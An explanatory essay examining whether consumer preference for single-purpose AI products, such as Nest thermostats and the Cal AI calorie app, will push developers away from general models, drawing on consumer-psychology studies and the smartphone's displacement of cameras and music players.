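# Consumer Demand for Narrowly Focused AI Products and Its Effect on the Development of General AI

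## What makes an AI product narrow or general?

Some consumer products that use artificial intelligence (AI) do one job, such as a thermostat that works out a heating schedule or a phone app that counts the calories in a meal. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, accepts almost any request. Many product designers, investors and researchers argue that people prefer to buy AI that does one job well. Some of them conclude that the market will steer developers towards specialised systems and away from general capability, which is a single model's ability to do many different tasks, including ones nobody specifically built it for.

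That conclusion depends on whether "narrow" describes the product, the model inside it, or the research programme of the company that built the model. A product is narrow if people buy it for one purpose. The model is the computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces an output, such as a list of foods. A company may put a very general model inside a narrow product, and may keep trying to make that model more general however many such products it sells.

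### Narrow and general models

Narrow AI is usually defined by the number of tasks it performs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, defines it as AI for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Its examples are ranking web search results, classifying animals by species and playing chess. The task can also be difficult, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies self-driving cars as narrow systems.

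A general model, which researchers also call a foundation model, is a large model trained on broad data. People can use it for many tasks or adapt it to one. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, chose the name because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base from which others make task-specific models. "Broad" is hard to define, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests counting data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a huge collection of web pages would qualify but a set of weather records would not.

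Researchers disagree about where narrow ends and general begins. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Levels of AGI, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, sorted systems into narrow and general with nothing in between, and classed image generators and programs that predict protein structures as narrow. Bengio and colleagues count both as general-purpose. They include the protein programs because people can adapt the same model to other work, such as designing peptides (short chains of amino acids). Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task a human can. Treating generality as a matter of degree seems right, though it makes little difference for many consumer products, since a thermostat and ChatGPT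 would be near opposite ends of any scale.

### How a general model ends up in a product

A general model gets its breadth from pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building one. Developers give the model an enormous amount of text, and often images and audio, and have it predict hidden parts, such as a missing word in a sentence. When a prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make a better one more likely. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use billions or trillions of examples. To fill gaps in recipes, contracts and computer code, the model has to learn patterns from all of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions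 of dollars.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. For instance, a developer might train a general model further on a large collection of medical scans to make it better at radiology. This blurs the line between narrow and general AI somewhat, because narrow AI includes systems adapted to one task as well as systems built for it from the start. A fine-tuned model can therefore count as narrow even though it began as a general model.

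A company can use a general model it doesn't own by paying for access through an API (application programming interface). The API lets the company's software send a request, such as a photograph and a question about it, to the model developer's computers and receive the answer. The customer sees only the company's own app. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model into a system, whether the firm made the model itself or gets it from another company under contract.

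The AI Act also distinguishes models from products. Under *Recital 97*, a model becomes an AI system only once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with two names that people often confuse. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Official vocabulary is not fully settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds few definitions of a model, many of which explain the word only by reference to systems.

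### A thermostat, a calorie counter and ChatGPT

The Nest Learning Thermostat, which dates from 2011, is a narrow product with a narrow model. Its software starts with an empty schedule. Nest's *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a version that treats each turn of the dial as a sign of the temperature the user wants at that hour on that day of the week, and an untouched dial as a sign that the user is satisfied. The software also uses the room temperature and whether anyone is home. Another part, which Nest explains in a separate paper, learns how the temperature in a particular house responds to heating, cooling and weather.

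None of this requires broad data. In Nest's own six-week trial, people with an improved version of the software adjusted the temperature 8% less often than people with the old one, and edited their schedules 31% less often. A narrow model can evidently get better at its task without becoming more general. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the current version can also use the location of the user's phone, but only to change the schedule.

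Cal AI looks just as narrow in its App Store listing, where it offers only a nutritional breakdown of a meal the customer photographs. But it runs on general models. TechCrunch's *Photo calorie app Cal AI, downloaded over a million times* reports that the app uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with a technique that looks up relevant information and adds it to the request to improve accuracy. Two teenagers built the app, which they probably could not have done if they had first needed to train a large image model. The company claimed more than $2 million in revenue in one month. TechCrunch could not confirm that figure, though Google Play showed over a million downloads.

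ChatGPT is a general product built on general models. People use the same window to ask for help with an essay question, a tax problem or code. They can also upload a photo of their lunch and ask about the calories, so OpenAI both supplies Cal AI and competes with it.

A developer's research programme can differ from its products and from any particular model it has built, so a single product or model may not reveal the developer's research aims. Google sells the Nest thermostat and also develops Gemini. Google DeepMind made AlphaGo, a program that only plays the board game Go, and later wrote *Levels of AGI*, which defines stages of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people across the full range of mental work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) continues that effort with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI system should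 be able to match.

### From one system per task to general models

In 2017, successful AI was still narrow. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) reviewed some of the most successful systems of the preceding decades: the chess computer Deep Blue, the self-driving car Tartan Racing, the quiz-show winner Watson and AlphaGo. None of them could perform another's task. IBM was developing versions of Watson for healthcare and other fields, but Bundy expected each version to be narrow too. He foresaw "a zoo of highly diverse AI machines", each with as much intelligence as its task required. He also considered a "Big Switch", which would make a general product out of narrow models by passing each request to whichever system suited it. He reported that researchers generally thought this inadequate because it would not combine different mental processes as people routinely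 do.

Bommasani and colleagues trace the earlier stages of this change through what different AI applications had in common. From the 1990s, many applications shared a learning algorithm, though for harder tasks experts still had to specify by hand what the software should look for in a picture or a sentence. After about 2010, applications increasingly shared the design of the neural network, the layered structure that most current models use, but each task still generally needed its own trained model.

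At the end of 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that other people could fine-tune for a wide range of tasks. By 2021, almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of BERT or one of a few similar models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, often did not need fine-tuning. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. It could attempt a new task from a written description alone, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated.

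Google soon put BERT into its search engine, where probably few users noticed it, and GitHub, a platform for programmers, released the coding assistant Copilot, built on an OpenAI model called Codex. In November 2022, ChatGPT let the public talk directly to a general model. Bundy's account of the models is therefore out of date, though his zoo could still prove to describe the products fairly well.

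### Drills, blenders and electric motors

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Building AI products*, argues that general technologies reach buyers as single-purpose goods. He gives the example of the electric motor, a general-purpose technology that many industries use and that prompts further invention in each. Consumers buy motors as parts of drills, washing machines and blenders. Evans makes a similar point about computers and smartphones, which replaced typewriters, calculators and music players but do each job through a separate piece of software. For AI, he describes two alternatives to the all-purpose chatbot. A company can confine its product to one field and design the interface around that, or it can hide the model inside other software so that users don't know they are using AI.

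The comparison is persuasive about products but much less helpful about the models inside them. Blenders contain motors, so demand for blenders increases demand for motors. But manufacturers use different motors in blenders and washing machines, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI in a focused product would be general or specialised.

This pattern may also fail for AI altogether. A motor alone can't drill a hole in a wall, but a general assistant can often do a user's task without another product built around it. Evans himself accepted in 2024 that large language models, the general models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, might break the pattern and leave no room for thin products built on them. He did not think they could do that yet.

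### The product, model and direction claims

The argument that consumers will steer AI away from general capability contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The product claim is that the AI products that succeed with consumers will be focused ones. Here, a product is focused if a company sells it for a single job, whatever kind of model it uses. Records of what people download, use and keep paying for are direct evidence about the claim. Experiments in which buyers choose between simple and many-featured goods are also relevant, as is the history of cameras and music players after the smartphone arrived. Heavy use of general assistants is evidence against the claim.

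The model claim is that the models inside successful products will themselves be specialised. Sales figures cannot test this, since Cal AI's would look the same whether the app ran on a general model or on one trained only on food data. The useful evidence is which models products run on, and how specialised models compare with general ones in cost and accuracy. A specialised model made by fine-tuning a general one supports the claim only weakly, because somebody still had to build the general model.

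The direction claim is that consumer demand will make developers put less effort into general capability. Testing it means looking at where developers put their money and staff, what they say they are trying to build, and which models they release. Even a clear move away from general capability would not be enough to confirm the claim, because a developer might make that move because of costs or safety rules rather than consumer demand. The claim could also be false even if focused products sold very well. Bommasani and colleagues point out that building a general model and deploying it are separate decisions, and that a developer may build one purely for research.

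## Why would a market reward narrowly focused AI?

At its strongest, the argument that consumers will steer AI away from general capability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People pay to have a particular need met.
2. A focused product meets that need more reliably, more simply and at lower cost than a general one.
3. Revenue decides what firms develop.
4. Firms will therefore develop focused AI rather than general capability.

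This case combines arguments that different writers make separately. Benedict Evans has done most to explain why focused products are simpler to use. Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and later led Nest, bases his argument mainly on reliability, and the venture capitalist Phin Barnes bases his mainly on cost. Fadell and Barnes both invest in start-ups, so they know the market well but also have a financial interest in it.

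### Accountants and VisiCalc

A buyer has little reason to pay for capabilities she will never use. Barnes (2024), in *The Real Value of AI Isn’t General Intelligence*, points out that a manufacturer doesn't need poetry from the AI that controls its robot arms. A drug company likewise doesn't need its drug discovery model to handle customer service.

Evans, in *Looking for AI use-cases*, gives a fuller example from the early years of the personal computer. Dan Bricklin saw a professor making a spreadsheet in chalk on a blackboard and realised software could do this. He made VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet, which let accountants do a week's work in an afternoon. An Apple II that could run it, with a disk drive, printer and monitor, cost about $12,000 in 2024 money. Accountants who saw the program were ready to pay that immediately.

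A lawyer at the same demonstration might have been just as impressed but bought nothing, because lawyers don't make spreadsheets. Lawyers needed word processors, and graphic designers needed programs such as Photoshop, which took longer to arrive. The Apple II was already a general machine, but VisiCalc showed accountants what they could do with it.

The example is good evidence that people buy a general technology for a particular use, but not that they want a separate product for each use. Barnes's manufacturer has one large need, whereas a household has many small ones, such as a letter to the landlord, a recipe or help with a child's fractions. If 40 such needs are worth 50 cents a month each, few people will bother with 40 apps, but one assistant that handles them all could be worth $20 a month.

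### The blank box problem

A general assistant opens with an empty text box. In *Unbundling AI*, written a year after ChatGPT's launch, Evans compares this to an empty spreadsheet, which can do so many things that it's hard to know where to start. Microsoft now opens Excel with a page of templates for this reason. Users who find a good use for a chatbot then have to remember the wording that worked. A focused product replaces the wording with buttons. A patient person could manage a small firm's invoices in Excel, but the developers of QuickBooks, an accounting program, have already worked out most of the steps.

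Buttons and menus can also contain expert knowledge. Evans once asked a chatbot how many elevator operators had worked in the United States over the years, and it failed. He thought a human intern might have failed too. The census has changed its definitions every few decades and no longer counts the occupation, and Evans eventually typed in the numbers by hand from scans of old statistical yearbooks. An expert could build knowledge of these definitions and sources into a dedicated app once. With an open text box, each user has to supply it every time or hope that the model learned it in training.

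Evans thinks the more serious difficulty is that somebody first has to notice the use. People know they do their taxes, but they don't see much of their other work as separate tasks that software could take over. Bricklin therefore had to see that software could do spreadsheets, build the program, and tell accountants about it. Large companies now use hundreds of software products, many of which do things their staff could do in Excel. Companies buy these products because the maker of each one has already identified a problem and built a way to solve it.

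Evans doubts that conversation would suit every task even if the chatbot had human-level intelligence, so this reasoning doesn't depend on chatbots making mistakes. A person editing a photograph or a document sees it change as she works and can tell how far she has got. With a chatbot, she sends a request, waits, and sends another if she doesn't like the result.

### Reliability and cost

Fadell's case against general chatbots is that they make things up. At a conference in October 2024, he called for specialised, transparent systems instead of general-purpose language models, according to Slashdot's *'I'm Not Just Spouting Shit'* (2024). He cited a University of Michigan study that, he said, had found invented material in 90% of patient reports written by ChatGPT.

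Fadell had probably misremembered a news story from a few days earlier. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that a Michigan researcher had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts he inspected. But those were transcripts of public meetings, and the program was Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Fadell's worry about medicine was still reasonable, since hospitals were using tools built on Whisper despite OpenAI's warning against using it in high-risk fields.

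He explained his reasoning more fully in a January 2026 podcast interview, Newcomer's *Tony Fadell Unfiltered on Apple, OpenAI & the Next Big Device* (2026). In his view, very large models make things up partly because they can't identify whether a question is medical, legal or something else, and they produce an answer anyway. He compares them to a know-it-all whom no employer would hire. A company that trains its model on information from one field can also set strict limits on what the model will answer. His example is Nabla, a company he has invested in, whose software listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes.

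A system with few tasks is also easier to test. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that developers usually run tests before they release a new version. They can write good tests for software that transcribes appointments, but it is much harder to know what to test in a system that is supposed to do anything.

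There is some evidence that specialisation helped Nabla. Burke and Schellmann describe a study that found 187 cases of invented text in more than 13,000 short audio clips transcribed by Whisper, or about 1.4%. Nabla (2024) ran its own model on those 187 clips, and its reviewers found no invented text. The comparison favours Nabla, because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. A model that failed just as often, but on different clips, would probably have failed on only two or three of these. Still, audio that confuses one model is likely to confuse others, so the result is some evidence that Nabla's model invents text less often.

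Reliability may matter less to consumers than to hospitals. Insight Partners' *From software to hardware* (2026) summarises an October 2025 talk in which Fadell contrasted medical, legal and financial tools with consumer apps, where the worst outcome might be a bad photo filter. He praised medical note-taking and insurance coding, where the AI never deals directly with the end user. Both are good examples of focused AI but weak evidence about what ordinary shoppers will reward.

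Specialised AI may also cost less to run. Barnes expects a system with human-level general intelligence to use more electricity and memory than a specialised one and to respond more slowly, and he asks whether it would run on a phone at all. Fadell thinks people won't pay $200 or $1,000 a month for AI agents, so models will have to become small enough to run on devices in their homes and pockets. Even if both predictions are right, they favour specialised models only where those models do the job about as well as general ones.

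### How sales might shape research

Revenue could influence AI development because sales pay for staff and computer chips, and investors look for companies that resemble the last success. A firm that spends heavily on abilities its customers don't use will also have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Barnes expects models to become "good enough", after which developers will turn to specialised applications and compete to make their models easy to build into other products.

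The forum post argues that most firms that use machine learning choose simple models because no competent data scientist would use a sophisticated one where a simple one would do. Larger models also bring diminishing returns. If each doubling in size cut a model's prediction error by 5%, starting from an error of 100, the first doubling would remove 5 points and the tenth only about 3, though the model would by then be over a thousand times its original size. The post adds that people are already good at planning, while machines are good at jobs such as checking huge numbers of images, so most firms would do better to hire people and buy tools that help them than to build a machine that could do everything.

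The post also contains a strong objection to its point about diminishing returns. The best search engine can be 100 times as profitable as the second best, so raising a model's performance from 97% to 98% might earn far more than raising it from 96% to 97%. In a market like that, a developer could sensibly keep paying more for smaller improvements.

### Could one model do any task?

The case for focused products would be weakest if a sufficiently capable language model could do any task without anyone writing software for it, a possibility Evans himself describes. He imagines asking one to dispute a parking ticket or file a tax return. The model would work out what data it needed, find the right websites, ask the user questions, read a photo of a mortgage statement and fill in the forms.

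He gave two reasons for doubt in 2024. The first was that models still made too many mistakes, which has become a weaker reason as they have improved. The second was that the user would still have to think of the task. That seems right for work that people don't recognise as a task, but someone with a parking ticket already knows what they need, because the ticket comes with a deadline and a fine. The blank box is much less of an obstacle in such cases, so a focused app has to win by being more accurate or more convenient.

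Noticing a use also needn't lead to a new product. Suppose accountants in 1979 had owned a machine that could make a spreadsheet on request. They would still have needed somebody like Bricklin to give them the idea, but he could have written it as a paragraph of instructions for them to pass around. Evans accepts that AI might remove most of the work of building software, but he thinks somebody would still have to turn the idea into something tangible and sell it. That is true of many business products but less obviously true of a tip a friend can send in a message.

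An assistant might even do some of the noticing. In the Newcomer interview, Fadell says that an AI system with access to a person's history, location and surroundings could understand a very short request. With the same access, it could presumably find an email about a parking fine and offer to deal with it. Evans also asks whether a model could generate the menus and buttons for a task as the user needs them, in which case the user would no longer face a blank box.

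In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) still proposes that general use will need apps and that AI developers can't build or generate them all. He also suspects that the blank chat box helps explain why many people use ChatGPT only occasionally. But for a market to reward focused products, they must be easier to use today, keep enough of an advantage as assistants improve, and each serve a need common enough for somebody to build a business around it.

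### What runs inside a focused product?

If focused products do win, the models inside them will be specialised only if the products' advantages come from specialised models. Most of the advantages Evans describes come instead from buttons, sensible ways of organising a task, and sales staff who understand what a law firm needs. He wrote in 2023 that the industry might end up with many small, cheap models or a few very large, general ones. Either way, he expected that general systems would often sit behind single-purpose screens. He later called this outcome "the new SQL, not the new HAL9000". SQL is a standard database language that many products use without their customers knowing, while HAL 9000 is the all-purpose talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

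Fadell does think that the model itself should be specialised, but Nabla is an awkward example for him. Nabla (2024) reports spending three years and $5 million collecting and labelling 7,000 hours of medical audio to train its own speech model. It built that model from Whisper, the same OpenAI model that had been inventing text. Some people would call Whisper narrow too because it only handles speech, although it transcribes speech on any subject.

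The rest of Nabla's product depends more clearly on general models. The company splits each draft note into separate facts and uses a large language model to check them against the transcript. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the product launched as a browser extension that ran on GPT-3. Nabla is therefore evidence that focused products can succeed, but much weaker evidence that they will not need general models.

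A change in Barnes's position makes the same difficulty clearer. In 2024 he saw the economic opportunity in "narrow, cost-efficient models". In a revised version of his argument for a November 2026 event, Every's *After automation*, he sees it in models that are "good enough" at general reasoning and exceptional at specialised tasks. His example is models that companies have trained further on their own data, which still need a general model to start from.

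The standard for "good enough" may also keep rising. If one tax app improves because its AI supplier releases a better general model, customers may no longer be satisfied with a competitor that uses last year's model. The argument that demand for focused products will lead to specialised models therefore depends on specialised models keeping pace with general ones.

### Would developers give up on general capability?

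General capability can keep advancing even if only a few companies pursue it, and the forum post says that a small number have the resources and motivation to do so. The post may well be right that most firms have no reason to build advanced models. It also says that most firms don't use the most advanced models, "at least not directly", and that qualification is important because a company that would never train such a model can still rent one, as Cal AI does, and pass some of its customers' money on to the developer.

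Revenue may also have less influence over research than the argument requires. Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, who said in 2026 that two research leaders set the company's long-term direction. In her account, researchers bring her something new after months of work and ask how she will use it in ChatGPT or in products for businesses, so the product team looks for a use after the research is done. Her remark concerns only one company, but OpenAI is among those whose choices matter most.

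OpenAI can work in this way partly because its customers don't cover all its costs. Evans notes that OpenAI lacks the income from older businesses that Google or Microsoft can spend on computing, and has relied on raising capital and on other companies' balance sheets. Its investors presumably care about revenue, but they may be betting on sales many years away, from systems that don't exist yet. If expected revenue guides development, the popularity of today's focused apps is only weak evidence about what developers will do. The argument also requires that investors expect specialised AI to earn more than general AI, and that developers can't profitably pursue both.

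A successful focused company may help to pay for research into new kinds of model. Nabla has an exclusive partnership with Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a research company founded by Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta. Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) explain in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* that Nabla will get early access to AMI's world models, which are meant to learn how the world behaves rather than only how people write about it. Axios (2026) reports that Nabla's Alex LeBrun became AMI's chief executive and that the two companies hope to move from assisting with medical notes to automating them fully. Similar products were crowding the market for medical note-taking, so Nabla had a commercial reason to look for a more capable model.

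Fadell doesn't accept the argument's conclusion either. He told Newcomer that everybody wants an assistant like the one in the film *Her*, which talks about anything and helps with whatever comes up. He recommends models for specific applications because the technology for that assistant isn't ready, and he expects developers to "creep into it" one application at a time.

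## Do buyers prefer products that do one thing?

Much of the research on this question predates ChatGPT and used products such as video players, toothpaste and camera phones. People in these experiments tended to believe that a product that did only one thing did it better, and many were happier with a simpler product once they had used it. But when they had to choose, they often took the product that did more.

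### Preferences before and after use

*Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies of how people weigh a product's capabilities against its ease of use. In one, participants were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with seven, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*. A newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International notes that even novices wanted the most features, although they expected more trouble using them than experts did.

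Using the product changed many people's minds. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2006) reported that 66% of participants preferred the model with the most features before use, while afterwards 56% preferred a simpler one and 44% still did not. Thompson and colleagues explain that people give more weight to capability before they use a product and to ease of use once they have tried it.

Buyers' expectations also depend on how similar a product's features are. Texas McCombs' *Marketers Can Manage ‘Feature Creep’* describes experiments with smartphones and smart home systems, in which people again expected products with more features to be more capable and harder to use. Participants rated the usability of a smart home system with many features at 3.56 when the features were very different and 4.13 when they were very similar. They also expected products with very different features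 to perform worse.

### The number of features that sells best

Thompson and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how many features a company should include in a product. In the model, choosing the number of features that attracts the most first-time buyers means including too many, which can reduce what each customer is worth to the company over time. The more a company cares about future sales, the fewer features it should include.

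An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* features give a benefit of 8√*n*, so each new feature adds less than the one before, and each feature also adds one unit of difficulty. A shopper values the product at 8√*n* − *n*, which is highest at 16 features. At home, the difficulty turns out to matter twice as much, so the owner values it at 8√*n* − 2*n*, which is highest at 4 features. The 16-feature product is worth 16 in the shop and 0 at home, while the 4-feature product is worth 12 in the shop and 8 at home. A company that cares equally about first and later sales would include about 7 features.

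Thompson and colleagues suggest that companies consider selling more products, each more specialised. Their follow-up article for managers, *Defeating Feature Fatigue* (Harvard Business Review, 2006), recommends products that do one thing very well and gives the iPod as its example. In 2007, Apple announced the iPhone, which combined a music player with a phone.

### Two-in-one toothpaste

People may also think a product is worse at one job merely because it does another. In *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, Chernev (2007) gave 227 Northwestern University students short descriptions of toothpastes, detergents, shaving creams, cold medicines and vitamins. For example, toothpaste A prevented cavities, toothpaste B whitened teeth, and toothpaste C did both. The students rated each product on each feature from 1 to 9.

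Averaged over the five kinds of product, students who saw all three options rated A at 7.59 on its own feature and C at 6.21 on the same feature. The descriptions didn't justify this difference. Both toothpastes, for example, made the same claim about cavities. Students rated C lower because they compared it with A, the specialist in that feature. When students saw C beside B alone, they rated it 7.24 on A's feature, but when they saw it beside A alone, they rated it 6.23.

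The comparison also helped the specialist. Students rated A at 7.10 on the feature it advertised when B was the only alternative, and at 7.59 when C was also an option. A's rating on the feature it did not advertise fell from 3.58 to 2.77.

Chernev attributes this to what he calls a zero-sum heuristic. People expect the options to be about equally good overall, so if one has an extra strength, they assume it also has a weakness. A high price is a weakness they can see, so it should give them less reason to imagine a hidden one. Before they rated the products, Chernev asked some of the students what they thought the products would cost. In two-thirds of the answers the all-in-one was the most expensive, and in those cases its rating beside both specialists was 7.18 instead of 6.21. But people who expect a product to cost more may simply think better of it, so Chernev set the prices himself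 in a second experiment, with 74 students.

| | All options at the same price | All-in-one priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| All-in-one's rating on the first feature | 5.99 | 6.89 |
| Specialist's rating on the same feature | 7.53 | 7.38 |
| Share of choices that went to the all-in-one | 54.1% | 74.3% |

The students thought the all-in-one was clearly worse at each job, but they still chose it more than half the time when prices were equal. When it cost more, for instance $2.99 instead of $1.99 for toothpaste, they chose it nearly three-quarters of the time. The evidence for this price effect is limited, because each percentage comes from only 18 or 19 students making four hypothetical choices each. Chernev also warns that a higher price could reduce sales where buyers care a lot about price.

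Chernev also framed the choice differently in the two experiments. He told the 227 students to assume that one feature was their main concern, and their choices followed the same pattern as their ratings. He asked the 74 students only which product they would choose. Someone with one pressing need may therefore prefer the specialized product, while someone with two needs who will buy only one product chooses the all-in-one. Barnes's manufacturer with robot arms resembles the first buyer, and most households resemble the second.

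### Why a second job makes the first seem weaker

Psychologists have found a similar doubt, called the dilution effect, in which people think something is less effective for one goal if it also serves another (Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski, 2007). A mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth seems worse at whitening than one that only whitens. *Counterfinality* sets out the theory behind this, which is that people mentally link each goal to the means of reaching it. A second goal weakens the link to the first, which makes the mouthwash seem less effective.

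*Counterfinality* also proposes a reverse effect, in which something seems better for one goal because it harms another. Chocolate, for example, seems especially delicious to a person on a diet. This might help explain Chernev's price result, since paying more for toothpaste harms the goal of saving money.

*The perceived dilution of causal strength* (Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann, 2023) offers an explanation that is easier to apply to AI. If one of two chemicals that destroy red blood cells also has two other effects on the body, people tend to expect it to do less damage to the cells than the other chemical. Stephan and colleagues think people imagine a cause's power as a limited amount of fluid divided among several pipes. In their experiments, people did not expect this weakening when an effect could only be present or absent. The expectation also depended on how much power they assumed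 the cause had.

If people think about AI in this way, they should doubt a chatbot's legal advice more than its ability to set a timer, because advice can be better or worse, while a timer either goes off or doesn't. Their doubts should also shrink if they believe the model has more ability than its tasks require.

### Camera phones and cameras

Chernev's experiments didn't state how well the toothpastes performed. *Technology Convergence* (Han, Chung and Sohn, 2009) reports four experiments in which people chose between converged products, such as camera phones, and dedicated ones, such as cameras. They overwhelmingly chose the converged product when the technology performed poorly, but preferred the dedicated one when it performed well. News of a future improvement could also change their preference.

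*Consumer Preferences for High-Tech Product Forms* (Han, Chung and Sohn, 2005), an earlier conference paper, suggests that people have a separate minimum standard for each kind of product. For instance, a person might accept blurry pictures from a phone she carries anyway, but refuse to buy a camera unless its pictures are sharp. Only the phone meets her standard while the technology is poor, but the camera becomes worth buying once the technology is good enough.

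This finding counts against the assumption that general products must win as they get better. If it holds for AI, better models could increase the appeal of specialised apps, many of which run on the same models as general assistants and improve along with them. However, opening a second app is much less trouble than carrying a second device, so people may not judge general and specialised apps by such different standards. The choices camera owners made once phones took good pictures are also stronger evidence than an experiment, because they were spending their own money.

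### Does any of this apply to chatbots?

Feature fatigue probably applies less to chatbots than to video players. A video player with 21 features needs buttons and menus for them, but ChatGPT can get better at reading tax forms without any change to its interface. If each feature in the invented example above caused only a quarter as much difficulty, the shopper's ideal number of features would rise from 16 to 256, and the owner's from 4 to 64. Shoppers would still want more features than suited them at home, but the best product would be much broader. Some difficulty would remain, because users facing Evans's blank box still have to work out what the chatbot can do.

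People can also try a chatbot before they pay for it. Roland Rust, who co-wrote *Feature Fatigue*, advised shoppers to try several products before buying, and the follow-up article recommended that companies offer longer trials. A free version of a chatbot is a trial with no end date, and a monthly subscriber who finds the product tiresome can cancel. Feature fatigue should therefore lead to fewer bad purchases than it did with video players, but when it occurs, the company should lose customers sooner.

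Buyers' doubt that one product can do everything well seems more likely to remain. A chatbot's abilities differ from one another about as much as a product's features can, and the experiments Texas McCombs describes found that people expected worse performance from products with dissimilar features. In an Arizona State University dissertation, Eaton found that people judge additions to physical goods mainly by how practical they are, but judge additions to services by the risk of poor performance, because services are intangible. Chatbots are more like services in being intangible.

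Chernev's students could not test the toothpaste, but people can often test a chatbot. They can give the same photograph to a specialised editing app and a general assistant, then keep the better result. With medical or legal questions, users may be unable to tell which answer is right, so a specialist's reputation should matter more. Doubt about the general product may also depend on seeing the alternatives together, as it did for the toothpaste. An app store shows a tax app and a general assistant side by side, but someone who already has ChatGPT open may never compare them.

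How a company describes its product could also matter. Han, Chung and Sohn (2018), in *What's in a name?*, ran four studies of labels for products that combine several devices, beginning with 68 students at a Singapore university who considered what they would pay for a smartwatch. Labels that named a product's particular functions lowered its perceived value compared with more general labels, though they increased people's interest in upgrading. The researchers suggest that naming the functions makes them seem to compete with one another. If so, "assistant" may be a better description for a chatbot than a list of its functions.

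*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel? (2026)* describes an experiment that varies the number of functions in an AI product. Participants installed Outer Limits, a browser extension with an AI assistant for the discussion site Reddit, and the researchers randomly gave them a version with one function or three. The participants viewed a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines, then rated how intelligent the assistant seemed and how much they trusted it. This is a fairer comparison than one between two commercial products, which would also differ in brand and quality. But both versions work only on Reddit, so the experiment compares two focused products and does not test whether people would trust a medical app more than ChatGPT. Researchers could test that more closely by showing people identical answers from one model, labelled "medical assistant" for half of them and "general assistant" for the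 rest.

If people preferred the medical label, the result would support only the claim about products. A company can sell a general model under a specialist name, as Cal AI does, and perhaps gain the same advantage toothpaste A had over toothpaste C.

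## What happened to single-purpose devices when general-purpose ones arrived?

Cameras, music players and satellite navigation units (satnavs) lost most of their customers after the smartphone arrived, which suggests that people don't generally prefer products that do one thing. However, a few kinds of dedicated device survived, and some have grown.

### Word processors, cameras, satnavs and music players

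In the 1970s and early 1980s, many offices bought machines that did only word processing. Personal computers could run word processing programs as well as other software, such as the VisiCalc spreadsheet, and they gradually replaced these machines. Wang Laboratories, a leading maker of word processors, reached about $3 billion in annual revenue in the late 1980s and filed for bankruptcy in 1992. Wang also lost minicomputer customers to the PC, so its collapse is only rough evidence of what happened to dedicated word processors.

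The smartphone's effect is easier to measure.

| Product | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Compact cameras shipped | 108.5 million (2010) | 2.4 million (2025) |
| iPods sold | 54.8 million (2008) | 14.4 million (2014) |
| Garmin's revenue from car navigation | $2.5 billion (2008) | $0.6 billion (2018) |

The camera figures come from CIPA, the Japanese camera industry's association, as reported in Digital Camera World's *The compact camera came back from the dead* (2026). These figures exclude firms such as Leica and Kodak, which are not members. The other figures come from Apple's and Garmin's annual reports. Garmin's later figure includes systems it sold to carmakers, so its sales of satnavs to drivers probably fell further than the table shows.

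Apple stopped publishing iPod sales after 2014 and, as AppleInsider notes, discontinued the last model in 2022. Between 2008 and 2014, annual iPhone sales rose from about 12 million to 169 million. Apple therefore did very well by replacing the best-known single-purpose device of its time with a general-purpose one.

Compact cameras lost nearly all their buyers as phone cameras improved over the years. This is hard to reconcile with experiments by Han, Chung and Sohn, in which people preferred dedicated products once the technology performed well. According to Statista, phone makers first competed on megapixels and later worked on depth and low-light pictures, where dedicated cameras had been most obviously better. The researchers' idea that people have separate minimum standards for dedicated and general-purpose products may still be right. Phone pictures that were once acceptable only for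 a phone eventually became good enough for a camera, and most people then had no reason to own both.

### Why the phone won

People who carry a phone already have a camera with them, so they don't have to charge or remember to bring a second device. Phones could therefore replace dedicated cameras even while they took worse pictures, because people couldn't use a better camera they had left at home.

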